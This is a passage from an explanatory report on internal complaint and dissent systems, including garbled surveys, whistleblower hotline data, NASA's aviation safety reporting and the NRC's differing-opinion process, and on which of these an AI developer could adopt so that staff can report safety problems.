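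A garbled survey can't establish what happened at that committee meeting either. If many of the vice-president's staff say that managers pressure them to leave out bad results, the company learns of a pattern but not who changed which result, and the software generated some of the "yes" answers. Boudreau and colleagues suggest responses that suit this uncertainty, such as training or a more thorough annual review, and rule out dismissing a manager over a garbled report.

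At an AI developer, the most useful response would probably be to audit the vice-president's recent statements internally. The company could audit a random selection of other executives at the same time, so that an audit doesn't reveal that someone complained. This follows Chassang and Padró i Miquel's advice to first get people to complain, and then increase enforcement without making it reveal more about complaints. Evidence from test logs could support discipline, which the survey could not.

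Employers also have legal reasons to hesitate over escrows. In some American harassment cases, a company can defend itself by showing that it made reasonable efforts to prevent and correct harassment. Ayres and Unkovic think employers may fear that an escrow would make them look as if they had hidden complaints. To address this, the two recommend an intermediary that is legally separate from the company and an easy way to complain directly.

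It is unclear whether any AI developer uses a reporting escrow or a garbled survey. The anonymous lines at OpenAI and Anthropic are neither, because they pass a complaint on without waiting for another. WGBH's *A Tech Based Tool to Address Campus Sexual Assault* (2017) reports that Callisto's founder, Jess Ladd, said technology businesses were among the many organisations asking for her system, but she did not name an AI developer. A company could run a garbled survey without announcing it publicly, though it would have to explain the method to its employees for the protection to work.

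## What studies of complaint systems find about their effects on organisations

The best available evidence suggests that a large number of internal complaints is usually a good sign, at least at big American companies. Staff may file many complaints because they have bad managers or because they expect someone to act. There is much less evidence about complaints that accuse a particular person.

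### Companies that receive more complaints

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from the internal systems of more than 1,000 listed US companies. They looked at how many reports each company received, how much detail the reports contained and how often managers reviewed them. Companies with more reports had fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and the sums involved were smaller.

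*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a post by Stubben and Welch on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. They compared companies one standard deviation apart, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more than five-sixths of the others do. The more active company had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years the differences grew to 6.9 and 20.4 per cent. The first-year change in lawsuits is small: a company that would otherwise have had 50 pending would have about 48. Stubben and Welch also found no sign that companies with busier internal systems were reported to regulators more often.

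Companies with more complaints had fewer lawsuits, which fits the study's explanation that managers used the reports to deal with problems before they reached court. If complaints simply tracked wrongdoing, those companies should have had more lawsuits. But good management could also produce both results, even if the complaints prevented no lawsuits. An earlier version of the study found that companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) found something similar in lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the US government. Whistleblowers at badly governed firms were less likely to complain internally first, and those firms were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. To test whether complaints prevent lawsuits, a company could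 advertise its hotline at randomly chosen offices and compare what happened there with the rest.

The study is even weaker evidence about named complaints. Stubben and Welch knew the type of problem in each report, such as harassment or theft, but saw no names or specific text, so they could not tell who was accused or exactly what that person had allegedly done. Counting lawsuits and fines also leaves out some kinds of damage, such as the staff revolt that nearly destroyed OpenAI in November 2023.

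The data came from NAVEX, as Welch explains in the company's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it gains if executives believe that more reports are healthy. This doesn't make the result wrong, but other researchers cannot easily check it because the data are proprietary.

No known study has measured whether named complaints make AI developers safer. Such a study would be hard to do because there are few developers, serious incidents are rare, and the companies don't regularly publish complaint figures.

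### How many complaints investigators uphold

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators fully or partly upheld 44 per cent of allegations. They upheld 50 per cent of signed reports and 34 per cent of anonymous ones.

Some people may take less care over an accusation they make anonymously. Anonymous reports are also harder to investigate, since only 31 per cent of the people who made them returned to the system to follow up. But a company that ignored them would lose a great deal of accurate information, because more than half of all reports at the median organisation were anonymous. Safecall (2026), which also sells hotline services, says 56 per cent of its cases were anonymous.

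The subject of a report matters more than the signature. These figures pool the reports from all the organisations in NAVEX's data:

| Subject of the report | Share upheld in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Data privacy | 74% |
| Misuse of company assets | 74% |
| Health and safety | 64% |
| Harassment | 45% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

Investigators can often check a privacy breach or a missing laptop against records. To uphold a claim of discrimination or retaliation, they usually have to decide why a manager did something. A named complaint at an AI developer may involve both tasks, since investigators can use a test log to show that a statement was false but not what the person who made it intended.

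An unsubstantiated report is not necessarily false, let alone a lie. NAVEX uses "unsubstantiated" for reports that prove "inaccurate as reported". In the invented case, if the head of evaluations had honestly passed on an old result, investigators could properly record an accusation of lying as unsubstantiated, even though the test did fail and the engineer was right to speak up. Each organisation also classifies its own cases, and some investigators probably mark claims as unsubstantiated when they simply couldn't prove them.

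NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, which raises the share it reports as upheld. If an organisation closed 100 cases, 20 of them for that reason, and upheld 44 per cent of the other 80, it upheld about 35 per cent of all 100. Anonymous reports are probably excluded more often, so the real gap between signed and anonymous reports may be wider than 16 points.

Welch also writes that secondhand reports were more valuable and credible than people had thought. That may be partly because people who report firsthand often describe their own quarrels, which are hard to prove. This finding is a further reason to investigate secondhand complaints such as Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman.

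### How many people suffer retaliation

The 16 per cent in the table is the share of retaliation claims that investigators upheld, not the share of people who suffered retaliation after making a complaint. Only 1.2 per cent of the reports in NAVEX's data were mainly about retaliation, but someone who has just been punished for using a company's complaints system has little reason to use it again. NAVEX warns that a low number of such reports does not mean the risk is low.

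Surveys that ask people directly give far higher figures. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a membership body for organisations with ethics and compliance programmes, found that 79 per cent of US employees who had reported misconduct in 2020 said they suffered retaliation, up from 44 per cent in 2017. Managers' behaviour probably did not change that much in three years, so changes in the survey or the disruption of the pandemic may explain some of the increase. The answers are also employees' own judgements, and a person who gets a poor review after complaining can't always tell whether the complaint caused it.

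The true rate is uncertain, but these surveys give a better idea of what employees experience than a company's count of upheld cases does. An AI developer could run its own survey, perhaps using the garbling method that Boudreau and colleagues tested in Bangladesh.

### Aviation: removing the names

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

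The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System the next year so that warnings like this would reach everyone. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots have a strong reason not to tell it about their mistakes. It therefore handed the reports to NASA, which has no such power.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how people report aviation safety problems to NASA. Anyone, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, can describe a problem on a form and put their name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA can contact them with questions before it stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, normally keeping no copy. It deletes anything that could identify the reporter or anyone they named. NASA passes urgent hazards to the FAA without the names and publishes its findings for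 the whole industry.

The strip also protects people who admit their own mistakes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet all these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit to hold their licence.
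- The FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years.
- They sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace therefore has a selfish reason to report it, because a controller may have noticed too.

People who break the rules deliberately get no such protection. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the authorities with the names attached. NASA tells people not to use the system to report crimes, such as hijacking and drug running. It can still be hard to tell a mistake from a choice. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a case in which conduct was not deliberate but did not count as inadvertent either.

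NASA's reporting system is not much use for accusing a colleague of something short of a crime. If a mechanic reports that a supervisor pressed him to rush an inspection, NASA will delete the supervisor's name. Other airlines may learn that mechanics are under pressure, but nobody will question the supervisor because of that report. For that, the mechanic would also have to complain to the airline or the FAA.

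The FAA, which sponsors the Aviation Safety Reporting System, states that nobody has breached its confidentiality under NASA's management. If so, that is an impressive record over more than four decades. It is much harder to say how many accidents the reports have prevented, because although American flying has become far safer since 1975, airlines also improved their training and installed devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

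### Nuclear power: signing a dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, lets its staff object under their own names. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), employees can file a "non-concurrence" while a position is under review, or a differing professional opinion once the agency has decided. The NRC also opened the latter process to contractors, and described such an opinion as "a conscientious expression of a judgment or position" that differs from an established view or practice (NRC, 2015).

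Under the traditional process, a small panel of people who had not worked on the decision studied the objection. The dissenter could suggest candidates for one seat. The panel wrote a report, and a senior official then decided the matter and answered in writing to the dissenter, who could appeal.

Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could survive the shaking that nearby faults might cause. The panel disagreed with him and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014, but the agency had to answer his argument in detail.

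The process has changed several times. The NRC's Inspector General audited it in 2000, and a special NRC review panel later interviewed managers, panel members and people who had filed dissents. The NRC revised its rules based on both sets of recommendations.

The NRC counted 63 differing professional opinions since 2008, fewer than four a year, in its report to Congress, *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025). Dissenters appealed 25 of the decisions, and only one appeal changed the outcome. The agency concluded that appeals were not worth the resources and abolished them.

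That is a weak argument for abolishing appeals. Officials may write a more careful first decision when they know someone senior could review it, and the count would miss this benefit. One reversal could also justify 24 failed appeals if it corrected a serious error at a reactor. The figures also don't show how often the first decision agreed with the dissenter, or who turned out to be right.

The NRC had a better case for speeding up its process. The old process allowed 135 business days for a first decision and up to 92 more for an appeal, so a dissenter could wait almost a year. Nuclear News reports that the agency introduced a revised programme on 6 March 2026 and aimed to save time without weakening safety. The new targets are 20 days for a non-concurrence and 30 for a differing professional opinion, after informal discussions. Staff first rate each issue's importance, then record and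 close minor issues and send the most serious to other procedures. It is too early to know whether the shorter process catches as many errors.

A panel can decide that an earthquake calculation was wrong, but neither version of the process is designed to establish whether somebody lied. An accusation that an NRC official falsified the calculation goes to the Inspector General, who investigates misconduct at the agency.

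### What AI developers could copy

An AI developer could copy aviation's leniency towards honest mistakes by promising not to punish an engineer who promptly reports running the wrong version of a safety test. Engineers would then have less reason to hide their errors, and fewer would end up lying about small mistakes. The promise should not cover a vice-president who knowingly misled a committee, and the company would need to keep the names in any report of such deception.

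An AI developer could not easily copy the FAA's offer of immunity, which is valuable to pilots because the FAA can suspend their licences. No agency licenses AI researchers, so none has a similar penalty to waive. Researchers mostly fear losing their jobs, and only their employer can promise not to dismiss them.

An outside body could still collect reports from several developers, as NASA does from airlines. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research suggesting that employees may tell outside reviewers about breaches they have not mentioned to senior management. But removing names would protect these employees less than it protects pilots, because only a handful of people may have run a particular test on a particular model, while hundreds of crews might descend too early towards the same airport. The outside body could wait and publish only patterns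 from many reports, but that would cause the same kind of delay as a reporting escrow.

Dissent can also cost employees money if they own shares in their company. An engineer at an AI developer may own shares worth more than a house, and a complaint that delays a launch could reduce their value. Confidentiality may protect the engineer from angry colleagues who also own shares, but not from this loss. Many NRC employees don't face this risk when their dissent delays a reactor, because the agency bars them from owning shares in the nuclear industry.

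There are few AI developers to work for, and their executives often know one another, so a reputation for accusing managers could follow someone from job to job. But the companies also compete fiercely for researchers. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI in public and joined Anthropic the same month. A less well-known engineer who has accused a particular executive might find it harder to move.

The NRC's signed dissent would be the easiest of these ideas to adopt, because it works inside a single organisation and needs no regulator. Any engineer could write a one-page objection to a launch, which the committee would have to answer before releasing the model. Someone other than the manager whose work is in dispute should decide on the answer, and an engineer who still disagrees should be able to appeal to an independent director. A company would have to protect dissenters from dismissal, since its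 staff usually lack the job security of civil servants.

Putting both accounts in writing could also expose a false statement without requiring anyone to accuse anyone of lying. If an engineer writes that a cyberattack test crashed halfway through, and the vice-president replies in writing that it finished, the committee can check the log. If the log shows a crash, an investigator can ask the vice-president to explain the signed statement.
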